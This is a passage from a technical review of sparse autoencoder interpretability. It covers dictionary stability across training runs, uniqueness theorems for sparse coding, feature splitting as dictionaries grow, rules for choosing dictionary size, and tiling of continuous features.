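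Paulo and Belrose blame local optima of this kind, since the SAE's loss is not convex. But they did not rule out other explanations, such as the loss having several equally good solutions, which would produce the same mismatch. Song and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the training method. They generated data from 16 known features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time, a setting in which sparse codes are in principle unique. TopK SAEs recovered the known features with an average similarity of 0.97, while ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty reached only 0.63. Both were trained on the same data, so the gap must come from the penalty or from the optimization.

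Studies disagree about whether TopK or L1 SAEs are more consistent on real activations. Song and colleagues again found TopK more consistent, after choosing the most consistent settings for each type. Paulo and Belrose found L1 more consistent, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. In Gerasimov and colleagues' runs on GPT-2, with about the same number of active latents, 81% of the L1 latents were stable, compared with 52% of the TopK latents. However, the L1 SAE explained 83% of the variance, while the TopK SAE explained 89%.

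No optimizer can remove the rotation ambiguity of factor analysis. Take a matrix of loadings and rotate it by 45 degrees:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad WQ\approx\begin{pmatrix}1.41&-1.41\\0.71&0.71\end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns are the factors. In one fit they are $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, in the other $(1.41,\,0.71)$ and $(-1.41,\,0.71)$, yet

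$$WW^\top=(WQ)(WQ)^\top=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both fits therefore have the same likelihood on any data set. If the two factors lie in a plane in a 768-dimensional space, the data can determine the plane but not the axes within it.

Sparsity normally prevents a dictionary from being rotated freely, because a rotated dictionary needs more active latents. Gerasimov and colleagues built an exception by placing 80 synthetic features in general directions in a 32-dimensional space and 20 more in a single plane, with eight features active per data point. TopK SAEs found the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the other 20 reappeared across runs only about a quarter of the time, although the subspaces they spanned were more similar than expected by chance.

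On GPT-2, too, the atoms that fail to reappear span similar subspaces in different runs, but these subspaces are large. Their effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors really uses, is 59 to 65% of the model's 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, compared with about 80% for the stable atoms. Overlap between subspaces this large is much less informative than a match on a single plane, and some overlap is expected when both runs fit the same activations. Gerasimov and colleagues say that the synthetic case does not prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

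Lim and colleagues found that latents with many close neighbours reappeared more often than others. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region should leave room to rotate. Crowding (the mean similarity to the ten nearest atoms) was the best single predictor of stability. A mix-up between neighbours can't explain this, because stable latents and their matches were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the median for the second-best match was at most 0.03. Local crowding is therefore a poor sign of rotation, but rotation may still occur elsewhere in the dictionary, since ten close neighbours need not lie in a plane.

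Continuous features allow another kind of tie between dictionaries. Suppose a feature's activations lie evenly around a ring, as the weekdays roughly do. Three atoms 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point on the ring exactly, with at most two active at a time. Rotating all three by 60 degrees gives new atoms that do equally well. But each new atom has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to its nearest old one, so no latents count as shared at a threshold of 0.7, even though the ring is the same.

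Bhalla and colleagues name such ties as a natural source of instability. They compared SAEs of several types, with about 32,000 or 65,000 latents, on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They used optimal transport, which finds the best overall match between two collections and may spread one item over several partners. The atoms of different SAEs matched poorly, and the latents' activations on random text matched only slightly better. The match was strong on points from a single manifold, such as the colours, where the SAEs placed the points in consistent positions relative to one another.

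This supports the idea that dictionaries can differ while the geometry stays the same, but the comparison was between types of SAE, not between seeds of one type. Also, as Bhalla and colleagues point out in the same paper, any SAE that reconstructs well must preserve the geometry of the activations, so part of the agreement comes from the transformer.

### When sparse coding has only one answer

Research on sparse coding has found exact conditions that rule out such ties. In 2003, Donoho and Elad considered a known dictionary and defined its spark as the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them cancels out. If a code uses fewer than half that many atoms, no other code that sparse gives the same point. The toy dictionary with $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and the merged atom $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ has a spark of 3, so only codes with a single active latent are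 guaranteed to be unique, and the French recipe did have two codes.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, extended the question to dictionaries that have to be learned. Their guarantee requires that:

- each data point is exactly a sum of at most $k$ atoms, with no noise
- two different codes with at most $k$ active entries never give the same point, which they call the spark condition
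- the data contain enough examples of every combination of $k$ atoms
- the learned dictionary has the right number of atoms and rebuilds all the data exactly with at most $k$ of them per point.

Any method that meets these conditions recovers the original dictionary, apart from the order and scale of the atoms. The six single-topic toy texts roughly meet them with $k=1$, and two atoms can rebuild all six only if the atoms lie along the two axes. The guarantee covers every learning method because it concerns the data and the fit, but it doesn't provide a way to achieve that fit.

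Activations violate several of these terms. The TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with 64 active latents left about 11% of the variance unexplained, so the reconstruction is not exact. The required amount of data is also out of reach. With randomly drawn codes, the theorem asks for

$$N=(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$$

examples for $m$ atoms, which for 16,384 atoms and $k=64$ is about $10^{182}$. Those SAEs trained on a billion, or $10^9$. The number is what the proof needs, and far fewer examples may do in practice, but the theorem cannot vouch for an SAE of ordinary size.

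The spark condition is easier to satisfy, since atoms in general position meet it as long as $2k$ does not exceed the number of dimensions. It fails when many features share a plane, as in the synthetic case of Gerasimov and colleagues, where any three of the 20 atoms are dependent. It also becomes fragile at high $k$. Pythia-70m has 512 dimensions, so the condition cannot hold above $k=256$. Lim and colleagues found 64% of latents stable at $k=64$, 56% at 128 and 3% at 256. Dead latents account for part of this drop, but only about 16% of the live ones were stable.

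Donoho and Elad also showed that an L1 search is sure to find the sparsest code if the absolute similarity between every two atoms is below $1/(2k-1)$, which is about 0.008 at $k=64$. No dictionary of 32,768 atoms in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B can meet this condition, because by the Welch bound at least two of its atoms must have an absolute similarity of about 0.015 or more.

Later theorems need weaker assumptions. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, proved that some or all atoms can be recovered from noisy data even if the spark condition fails or the dictionary is too large. That fits the synthetic experiment, in which 80 of the 100 features survived. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives conditions for recovery when features outnumber dimensions and their number is unknown, but it still limits how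 many may be present in one data point.

Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes an SAE towards Hillar and Sommer's conditions, since it fixes the number of active latents and rewards exact reconstruction. In their own experiments, though, dictionaries of the wrong size differed between runs. With 80 true features and 160 latents, the learned dictionaries contained good matches for the true features (0.95 on average) but agreed less with each other (0.77), because the spare latents differed from run to run. With 800 true features and only 80 latents, the two figures were 0.75 and 0.60. The true number of features in a language model is unknown, and there may be no list of single directions to count. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an SAE can still return a reconstruction when the features violate its assumptions.

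### Anchoring, pooling and comparing subspaces

Archetypal analysis, which Cutler and Breiman published in 1994, restricts where atoms may lie. It describes each data point as a weighted average of a few archetypes, and each archetype must itself be a weighted average of data points. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, kept the second half of this rule and let the codes remain ordinary SAE codes. Averages over all activations would be too expensive, so they first reduced the data to 32,000 K-means centres, the rows of a matrix $C$, and set

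$$D=WC+\Lambda .$$

Here the rows of $D$ are the atoms, each row of $W$ holds non-negative weights that sum to 1, and $\Lambda$ lets the atoms differ slightly from the averages. On the toy data, the version without $\Lambda$ rules out an atom such as $(1,-1)$, which no average of texts can produce, but it permits one at the recipe, $(2,2)$. The constraint therefore excludes arbitrary directions but does not determine whether the dictionary contains a merged atom or its parts.

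On the image model DINOv2, with 2,000 atoms, the average similarity between matched atoms from different runs rose from 0.54 for a TopK SAE to 0.93, and the explained variance stayed at 89%. Two older related methods, semi-nonnegative and convex matrix factorization, were equally stable but explained only 67% and 55% of the variance.

Some of the gain may have little to do with finding the right features. In the published pseudocode, each atom starts at one of the fixed centres, so runs with the same centres have the same starting point. The archetypal atoms also resemble each other more than TopK atoms do. Judging by the reported stable ranks, a single direction accounts for about 17% of their total squared length, compared with 0.7% for TopK, and this alone makes any two such dictionaries look more alike. Tests with known answers give better evidence. On collages of known objects, the best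 single archetypal latent for each object detected it with about 95% accuracy, compared with 81% for TopK. The largest dictionaries in the paper, used to test how well atoms align with a classifier's own directions, had about 32,000 atoms. All of the models process images, so the remedy has yet to be tested on a language model.

Statisticians also have a remedy that doesn't change the model. Stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in 2010, fits a sparse model to many random subsamples and keeps the variables that most fits select. Gerasimov and colleagues did something similar, but varied the random seed instead of the subsample. They pooled the atoms of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 atoms most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and scored about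 as well on a standard set of benchmarks. They tested the method only on GPT-2, and it requires several training runs.

Lim and colleagues used six statistics from a single run, including crowding and average strength, to predict which latents would reappear in other runs, which avoids most of that computation. Their predictor scored a stable latent above an unstable one about 87% of the time. When transferred from Pythia-70m to Pythia-410m, with 16,384 latents, it did so 82% of the time. On GPT-2 it did worse than chance at first, but reached 77% after they rescaled the statistics to that model.

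It is less clear how much is lost by keeping only stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because unstable latents are active less often, and this still harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less. Most of the unstable latents responded to surface details such as word fragments or punctuation. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, nearly all stability disappeared, but automatic explanations could still score well, so checking whether latents reappear across runs detects something that the explanations miss. But stability also depends on frequency. In Song and colleagues' data, paired latents active on at most 2.4 tokens per million had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent. Keeping only stable latents will therefore tend to discard rare features, including any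 that matter a great deal on the few tokens where they occur.

Researchers have applied the remedy from factor analysis, comparing subspaces instead of axes, to somewhat larger models. Gerasimov and colleagues used it to compare whole sets of atoms on GPT-2. The nearest equivalent for single concepts is Bhalla and colleagues' comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, with up to 65,536 latents, but it depended on labelled examples of each concept. Without labels, someone must first work out which latents belong together, unless the method learns them as blocks.

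### Neurons as a fixed basis

All of these remedies try to stabilize a learned dictionary. In late 2026, Cammarata (*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*) and Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*) revived the alternative of reading the transformer's own neurons, which they consider mostly understandable one at a time. Anthropic had justified its turn to dictionary learning in 2023 by saying that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding.

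If the newer view is right, much of the problem disappears inside MLP blocks. Everyone who studies a given model has the same neurons, in the same order, whatever seed they use. The neurons also can't be rotated without changing the network, because the non-linear function acts on each one separately. For example, a ReLU turns $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$, but rotating the input by 45 degrees, applying the ReLU and rotating back gives $(1,-1)$.

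A fixed basis, however, is useful only to the extent that people can interpret it. Principal components are also reproducible, but few people expect each one to stand for a single concept. The case for neurons therefore depends on separate evidence about what they represent, such as the sparsity results of Arora and colleagues. A fixed basis also doesn't settle how to describe a continuous feature, which may involve several neurons at once. Two transformers trained from different seeds can have different neurons, so comparing them requires matching neurons, just as comparing SAEs requires matching features.

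Neurons could replace a dictionary in cases like Paulo and Belrose's MLP experiments. The residual stream is harder to decompose because it contains the token's initial embedding and everything the attention heads have added, as well as what the MLP neurons add. Researchers who want to decompose it still have to learn a dictionary and check which of its features reappear in a second training run.

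## Features that keep splitting as the dictionary grows

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can also differ because one has more latents. A small dictionary may have a single latent for punctuation, while a larger one has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Researchers call this feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an early case from Anthropic's work, in which a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, became three latents in a larger SAE, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text.

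Splitting is harmless if the new latents together are active on every case the old one covered. Anyone who needs the general category can get it back by checking whether any of them is active. But if the larger dictionary has no latent for semicolons, say, or nobody knows which latents belong together, the general category is lost. (If a punctuation latent survives but stays silent on commas, that is absorption, a separate failure.)

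### Why the general latent disappears

Suppose a transformer represents a comma as $p+c$, a full stop as $p+f$ and a question mark as $p+q$, where $p$ is a direction for punctuation, $c$, $f$ and $q$ are directions for the individual marks, and all four are perpendicular unit vectors. If an SAE has only one atom for these three marks, the atom that fits them best points along their average, which is mostly $p$. With three atoms, it can use one for each mark.

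With four atoms, the SAE could learn $p$, $c$, $f$ and $q$, the directions the transformer uses. But a comma would then need two active latents with a total strength of 2, while the single atom $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ rebuilds it with a strength of 1.41. The L1 penalty therefore favours the merged atoms, as with the French recipe, and so does TopK with $k=1$. The fourth atom is then unused, and the dictionary has no latent for punctuation in general.

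*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves a general version of this. At an optimum of the L1 objective, no latent is active only when some other latent is active. A comma latent alongside a latent for all punctuation would break this rule, so the absence of a general latent is poor evidence that the transformer lacks the general category. The proof assumes the best possible code for every activation, which a real encoder only approximates.

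Adding latents doesn't always separate categories more cleanly, either. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as the set of activations it applies to. They show that a ReLU latent, or a group of latents that must all be active together, can isolate such a set only if the smallest convex region around it contains no other activations. If the activations for commas lay in the middle of those for other punctuation marks, latents used this way couldn't isolate "punctuation other than commas", however large the dictionary.

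### One skewed cluster, many Gaussians

The same difficulty arises in choosing how many components a mixture model should have. A single cluster of French texts might contain mostly slightly French texts and a few very French ones. Its distribution is steep on one side and has a long tail on the other, whereas a Gaussian is symmetric, so the best single Gaussian is too wide on the steep side and too thin in the tail. With two Gaussians, a narrow one can cover the bulk and a broad one the tail. A third can improve the fit where those two overlap badly. Each added component improves the fit without corresponding to a new kind of text.

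Whether the improvement justifies another component depends on the amount of data. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard rule, accepts a model with $p$ more parameters if the log-likelihood rises by more than $\tfrac{p}{2}\ln N$, where $N$ is the number of data points. A one-dimensional Gaussian component has three parameters: a mean, a variance and a weight. Let $\delta_k$ be the amount by which the best mixture of $k$ Gaussians falls short of the true distribution, in average log-likelihood per text. BIC then moves from $k$ to $k+1$ components once

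$$N(\delta_k-\delta_{k+1})>\tfrac32\ln N .$$

The left side grows much faster than the right, so any improvement, however small, eventually suffices. With some invented but plausible shortfalls:

| Components | Shortfall per text | Texts needed before BIC adds another |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | about 320 |
| 2 | 0.003 | about 5,100 |
| 3 | 0.0005 | about 40,000 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | more still |

The process never ends, because no finite mixture of Gaussians exactly matches the skewed shape. If the cluster were Gaussian, $\delta_1$ would be zero and BIC would eventually select one component. In an experiment in *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023), BIC chose more than two components with only 1,000 points from two well-separated clusters, one of them slightly skewed.

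In *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) studied Bayesian mixtures that assign a probability to every possible number of components. They proved that if the assumed component shape is even slightly wrong, the probability of any particular number goes to zero as the data grow. With enough data, the model concentrates its probability on mixtures arbitrarily close to the true distribution. For any fixed $k$, mixtures of at most $k$ components stay at least some minimum distance from that distribution, so their probability goes to zero. The theorem needs some regularity conditions, which Gaussian components satisfy.

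In simulations with up to 10,000 points, the estimated number of clusters settled on the right value for Gaussian data but kept rising for data with a sharper peak. It also rose when only 1% of the data came from a different distribution. For gene activity in mouse brain cells, the estimate matched the accepted number of cell types with 100 cells, then exceeded it as Cai and colleagues added more of the 3,008 available cells.

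Assuming the correct component shape doesn't always prevent extra clusters. A Dirichlet process mixture has infinitely many potential components, and people have used it to infer from the data how many are in use. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, applied one to data from a single Gaussian of the assumed shape, and proved that the posterior probability of there being one cluster goes to zero as the number of points grows. This happens because there are many ways to split off a single point. In the simplest version of the model, the prior probability that all $n$ points form one cluster is $1/n$. Splitting off a particular point has prior probability $1/(n(n-1))$, and the $n$ possible splits of this kind have a total probability of $1/(n-1)$. A tiny extra cluster is thus about as probable beforehand as none, and giving one point its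 own cluster barely changes the fit. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, extended the result to many other component shapes. They stress that these models still estimate the overall distribution well, but that it is a mistake to read the number of clusters as a fact about the data.

### The same problem without labels

Neither theorem covers SAEs, which have no posterior over dictionary sizes and allow several active latents per point. Researchers also choose an SAE's size, so it is not an estimate that grows with the data. The closest parallel is a variant in which Cai and colleagues cap the number of components, and the estimate typically moves to the cap, whatever its value.

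Sparse coding has its own reason to keep splitting. If atoms have length 1 and strengths are non-negative, then for any exact reconstruction

$$\|x\|_2=\Big\|\sum_j z_jd_j\Big\|_2\le\sum_j z_j ,$$

with equality only when all active atoms point the same way. The cheapest code for an activation is therefore a single atom pointing straight at it. The seven toy texts about French and cooking lie on only three rays from the origin, so a fourth atom would be useless. In a language model, almost every token's activation lies on its own ray. Dorrell uses a result by Bach and colleagues from 2008 to show that a wide enough dictionary does end up with one atom per ray.

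Gaussian components multiply on a skewed cluster because they have the wrong shape, but the sparsity penalty favors splitting even when the data are exact sums of a few directions, as in the punctuation example. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an artificial distribution on which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower total of error and penalty than the best dictionary of two. The features behind that data had no broader and narrower levels for the larger dictionary to discover.

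Trained SAEs may stop splitting features well before the theoretical limit. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents on a network with 64 hidden neurons, trained on three small logic tasks. With a moderate L1 penalty, the measured number of features levelled off. With a very weak penalty it kept growing, although some of that growth may be redundancy, because such a penalty barely discourages extra active latents. It is unclear whether a similar plateau exists for language models.

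### Moving latents between dictionaries

A larger dictionary can also capture new information. Templeton and colleagues found latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller SAE had missed. Leask and colleagues transferred latents between SAEs of different sizes, a method they call stitching, to separate new information from finer versions of what the smaller SAE already captured. They used eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two from Gemma Scope, with about 16,000 and 33,000.

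They counted a latent in the larger SAE as novel if its cosine similarity to the most similar atom in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 (0.4 for Gemma). Adding novel latents to the smaller SAE mostly reduced its error. Adding the others mostly increased it, because the SAE then represented the same information twice. In the punctuation example, each merged atom has a similarity of 0.82 to the general one, so adding all three alongside it would increase the error in the same way.

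Leask and colleagues therefore swapped the similar latents instead of adding them. They linked all sufficiently similar latents across the two SAEs and swapped each connected group together. They converted the 768-latent SAE into one with 12,288 latents by alternating additions and swaps. Both kinds of step reduced the error on average.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the 768-latent SAE has a similarity of only about 0.3. When that latent is active, the smaller SAE's error rises 0.59 above its usual level, while the larger SAE's rises 0.29. Small dictionaries therefore miss some information. Some of the 657 may be due to a different random start rather than the larger size, since SAEs of equal size also differ in their latents.

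Other latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents of the smaller one, which is the opposite of a split. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, six latents can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one has to be active.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 atoms of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four per atom. It split an atom for Albert Einstein into pieces for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of an atom's pieces, GPT-4o-mini picked the right atom out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. The pieces also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072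 latents.

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. They conclude that SAEs don't find such a set at any size. The evidence against indivisibility is weaker than the evidence against completeness. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms, so its decompositions leave out much of each atom. Related concepts can also have similar directions even if the transformer treats each as a single unit, and the atom for Einstein may overlap with science for that reason alone.

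### Rules for choosing a size

On GPT-2, the SAEs' reconstruction error fell from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.21 with 49,152 and 1.14 with 98,304, so the error curve shows no obvious point at which to stop adding latents. With a billion tokens, BIC would hardly help, because its penalty per token becomes negligible, as it did for the skewed cluster. Each extra latent adds 1,537 parameters, so BIC would favor adding it only if it raised the log-likelihood by at least about 16,000. A latent that is active on one token in 10,000 would reach that with an average gain of 0.16 per activation.

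Statisticians have tried to repair such rules by tolerating a certain amount of misfit. Li and Huggins (2024), in *Structurally Aware Robust Model Selection for Mixtures*, choose the number of components $K$ that minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k\max(0,\,D_k-\rho)+\lambda K ,$$

where $n_k$ is the number of points in component $k$ and $D_k$ measures how far those points are from the assumed shape. Misfit below $\rho$ costs nothing, so a slightly skewed cluster can remain whole. The rule recovered the right number in simulations with up to 50 dimensions and three clusters. But someone has to choose $\rho$, by looking for a range over which the answer is stable or by using data with known labels. General-purpose estimates of $D_k$ also need exponentially more data as the dimension grows. There appears to be no published test of the rule on transformer activations, which have hundreds or thousands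 of dimensions.

The gap statistic, which Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie proposed in 2001, compares the clustering error on real data with the error on structureless data spread over the same range. The best number of clusters is the one at which the real data's error is lowest relative to the structureless data's. This works well for a few separate clusters. With an SAE, the gap could keep widening as the dictionary grows, for as long as the activations have finer structure.

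Stability rules set the number of clusters to the value at which repeated runs agree most. Song and colleagues' synthetic experiments suggest this could work for dictionaries if there is a true number of features, because runs agreed less when the dictionary was far too large or too small. On real activations, Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as the dictionary grows, so using the rule would just lead to a small dictionary.

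Hierarchical clustering doesn't require choosing the number of clusters in advance. It starts with every point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, and the user can cut the resulting tree at any level. A collection of SAEs of different sizes, such as Gemma Scope, also offers several levels of detail, but its latents don't form a tree. "Blue square" would have two parents, "blue" and "square", but a tree allows only one. A larger SAE trained separately also may not preserve the smaller one's latents at all.

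Nested dictionaries (Matryoshka SAEs) come closer, because several sizes are trained together and each contains the smaller ones. Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tried them with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) build a tree in which a latent can activate only if its parent does. Their examples also show that two latents can be active together without being a meaningful parent and child. A latent for political parties was active only when a latent for times of day and weekdays was weakly active too, although the two are unrelated. Another latent was active on 20% of all tokens and so looked like the parent of a great many others. They therefore also require the parent's atom to point towards the child's concept, and they found many more meaningful pairs in their own SAEs than in earlier designs. Nested and tree-shaped dictionaries can keep general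 latents alongside specific ones, but the researcher still chooses the dictionary's total size.

Another approach is to choose the dictionary that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting the dictionary itself. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey applied this to SAEs in 2024, using images of handwritten digits. The shortest description used latents for line segments rather than for whole memorised digits or tiny fragments. But the result depends on how one counts the bits. In the coloured-shapes example, with 8 bits per strength, naming two of six latents and their strengths takes about 20 bits per token, against 11 for one of nine merged latents. The three extra atoms add about 18,000 bits to the dictionary in a 768-dimensional model, but the shorter codes save that much after about 2,100 tokens. If a token's colour and shape always have the same strength, a code that sends the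 strength only once removes most of the difference. Without such knowledge, description length also favours the merged latents once there is enough data.

### Useful units or true ones

The statistician Christian Hennig argued in 2015 that data alone don't determine the true clusters, because the right clustering depends on its purpose. Leask and colleagues similarly recommend trying several dictionary sizes on the task at hand. For example, a single latent may be enough to detect punctuation, but studying how a model ends sentences may require a separate one for full stops. Barez and colleagues also advise researchers to present SAE latents as one valid approximate decomposition among several.

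A trained network, however, differs from most things people cluster because it computes with its own representations. Whether it handles commas and full stops by separate mechanisms doesn't depend on anyone's purpose. An experimenter could test this by suppressing the comma latent and checking whether only the processing of commas changes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* found no study that established such separate roles for the split latents it discusses.

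*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) offers some evidence that a network can have units of its own. The researchers decompose the network's weights instead of its activations, writing each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces. In training, they look for pieces such that only a few are necessary on any input and the rest can be removed in any combination without changing the output. They search for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

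This penalizes splitting. Suppose one piece of the weights, $A$, handles all punctuation. A split version would have one copy of $A$ for commas, another for full stops, and a piece equal to $-A$ so that the total still matches the real weights. On a comma, only the first copy is necessary, but removing $-A$ while leaving the full-stop copy gives $2A$, which changes the output.

In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, Bushnaq and colleagues found less splitting among these pieces than among the latents of transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input. This result comes from one small model, and a different definition of a simple piece might give different pieces. Because the pieces are units of computation, even a stable count of them wouldn't determine how many latents an SAE needs to describe the activations.

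## Curved concepts covered by many latents

Splitting can also affect features that vary continuously, such as temperature, age and the time of year. A language model may place the values of such a feature along a curve in activation space, and an SAE can cover the curve with many latents, each active on a short stretch of it. Researchers call this tiling. It has no natural stopping point, because one can always divide a stretch into shorter ones.

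### A ring and N directions

Take a ring of radius 1, like that of the weekdays, and an SAE with $N$ atoms spaced evenly around it. If only one latent may be active, the best code for a point at an angle $\varphi$ from the nearest atom has strength $\cos\varphi$ and misses the point by $\sin\varphi$. The worst points lie halfway between two atoms, so the worst error is

$$\sin(\pi/N),$$

or about 0.38 for 8 atoms and 0.13 for 24.

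Two perpendicular atoms $d_1$ and $d_2$ are enough to reconstruct the circle if two latents may be active at once and strengths may be negative. The point at angle $\theta$ is $\cos\theta\,d_1+\sin\theta\,d_2$. An SAE's strengths cannot be negative, so it needs three evenly spaced atoms, or four if it uses a positive and a negative atom for each axis. The error is zero in each case, so more atoms can't reduce it.

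More atoms can still lower an L1 penalty, because when the two nearest atoms reconstruct a point exactly, the sum of their strengths averages $\tan(\pi/N)/(\pi/N)$, which falls as $N$ grows.

| Atoms | Worst error, one active | Mean squared error, one active | Mean total strength, two active, no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.293 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.182 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.050 | 1.05 |
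| 24 | 0.13 | 0.006 | 1.01 |

Going from 4 atoms to 8 lowers the total strength by 17%, but going from 8 to 24 lowers it by less than 5%.

### Codebooks and anchor points

An SAE with one active latent is almost a vector quantizer. Paul Zador worked out in the 1960s how fast the error of the best codebook falls as it grows. For data spread smoothly over $d$ dimensions and a large number of entries $N$,

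$$\text{mean squared error}\approx c\,N^{-2/d},$$

where $c$ depends on $d$ and on how the data are distributed. Here $d$ is the intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates it takes to specify a point on the manifold. It is 1 for a circle, even though the circle lies in a plane. The table follows this rule closely. Three times as many atoms, 24 instead of 8, reduce the mean squared error by a factor of 8.8, and the formula predicts 9. The same improvement takes 9 times as many entries on the surface of an ordinary sphere and 729 times as many in six dimensions. (A latent's strength takes care of differences in length, so an SAE only has to cover the directions.)

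Quantization theory therefore describes tiling and predicts how many units it takes, but it assumes one active entry per point. Yu, Zhang and Gong (2009), in *Nonlinear Learning using Local Coordinate Coding*, drop that restriction. They learn anchor points and approximate each data point by a weighted combination of the anchors near it, using the weights as the point's local coordinates. On the ring, with two anchors per point and weights that sum to 1, the approximation lies on the straight line between the anchors. The worst error is $1-\cos(\pi/N)$, which is 0.076 for 8 anchors and 0.009 for 24.

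Yu and colleagues set out to cover a manifold with local units, and showed that a complicated function on the manifold becomes approximately linear in the local coordinates. For example, a museum might open only on Mondays and Thursdays. A linear function of the two ordinary coordinates of the ring of weekdays rises and falls once around the ring, so it cannot be high on only those two days. With one anchor for each day, a linear function of the local coordinates can have any value on each day. Neuroscientists also regard such codes as normal. Bhalla and colleagues drew their terms for tiling partly from research on place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that are each active in one patch of an animal's surroundings.

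When a dictionary covers a curved concept with many latents, a person who inspects them one at a time sees only fragments of the concept. Steering is also harder, because strengthening one latent moves an activation along a straight line and so off the curve. A linear classifier that uses all the latents together is not handicapped.

Like mixtures, anchor points work badly when several concepts occur together. Suppose an activation is the sum of a weekday and a colour's hue, each on its own ring of radius 1, in perpendicular planes. An SAE can tile the rings separately with 24 atoms each, or 48 in total. A method whose weights must sum to 1 needs an anchor for each of the 576 combinations. Bhalla and colleagues prove that none of these anchors comes close to either ring alone. In this example, each anchor's distance from the weekday ring is at least 1 minus the approximation error, because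 the anchor also includes some hue.

They therefore decided against using such methods to separate concepts that occur together. Local coordinate coding itself appears to be untested on transformer activations. The most similar method in their experiments is SpaDE, the SAE with learned prototypes and codes that sum to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B, SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance, compared with at least 84% for the ordinary SAEs.

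### Fewer active latents than dimensions

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked when an SAE has no choice but to use many atoms. Let $q$ be the dimension of the flat subspace that contains a feature, which is 2 for a ring. Consider the feature's activations of length $t$, and assume that their directions fill at least a small patch of the sphere in that subspace. If at most $k<q$ latents may be active and the error may never exceed $\varepsilon$, the number of atoms satisfies

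$$N\ \ge\ C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(q-k)/k},$$

for all sufficiently small $\varepsilon$, where $C$ depends on $q$, $k$ and the size of the patch. Once $k$ reaches $q$, a basis of $q$ atoms gives zero error, provided strengths may be negative.

The proof compares areas. Any $k$ atoms span a $k$-dimensional subspace, and the directions they can reconstruct well enough form a thin band around it. The band covers a share of the sphere proportional to $(\varepsilon/t)^{q-k}$. There are at most $kN^k$ ways to choose the active atoms, and the bands for these choices must together cover the patch, so $N^k$ must grow at least as fast as $(t/\varepsilon)^{q-k}$.

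For a 16-dimensional feature, halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by 32,768 if one latent may be active, by 8 if four may be, and by 2 if eight may be. With $k=1$ the exponent is $q-1$, which is also the intrinsic dimension of a patch on the sphere, so the rate matches Zador's. The result is new for the cases between one active latent and a full basis.

The assumption that a concept fills a patch of a sphere rules out some realistic shapes, such as a helix, which winds through three dimensions but is still a single curve. With one atom active at a time, the number of atoms needed to cover a smooth curve grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, however many dimensions the curve passes through. An estimate based on the subspace dimension is therefore too high for such curves.

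Dalili and Mahdavi also varied the number of active latents in an experiment. They trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents on artificial activations in 768 dimensions, each the sum of four out of 256 features plus a little noise. Then they counted the atoms behind 90% of what the SAE contributed within each feature's subspace:

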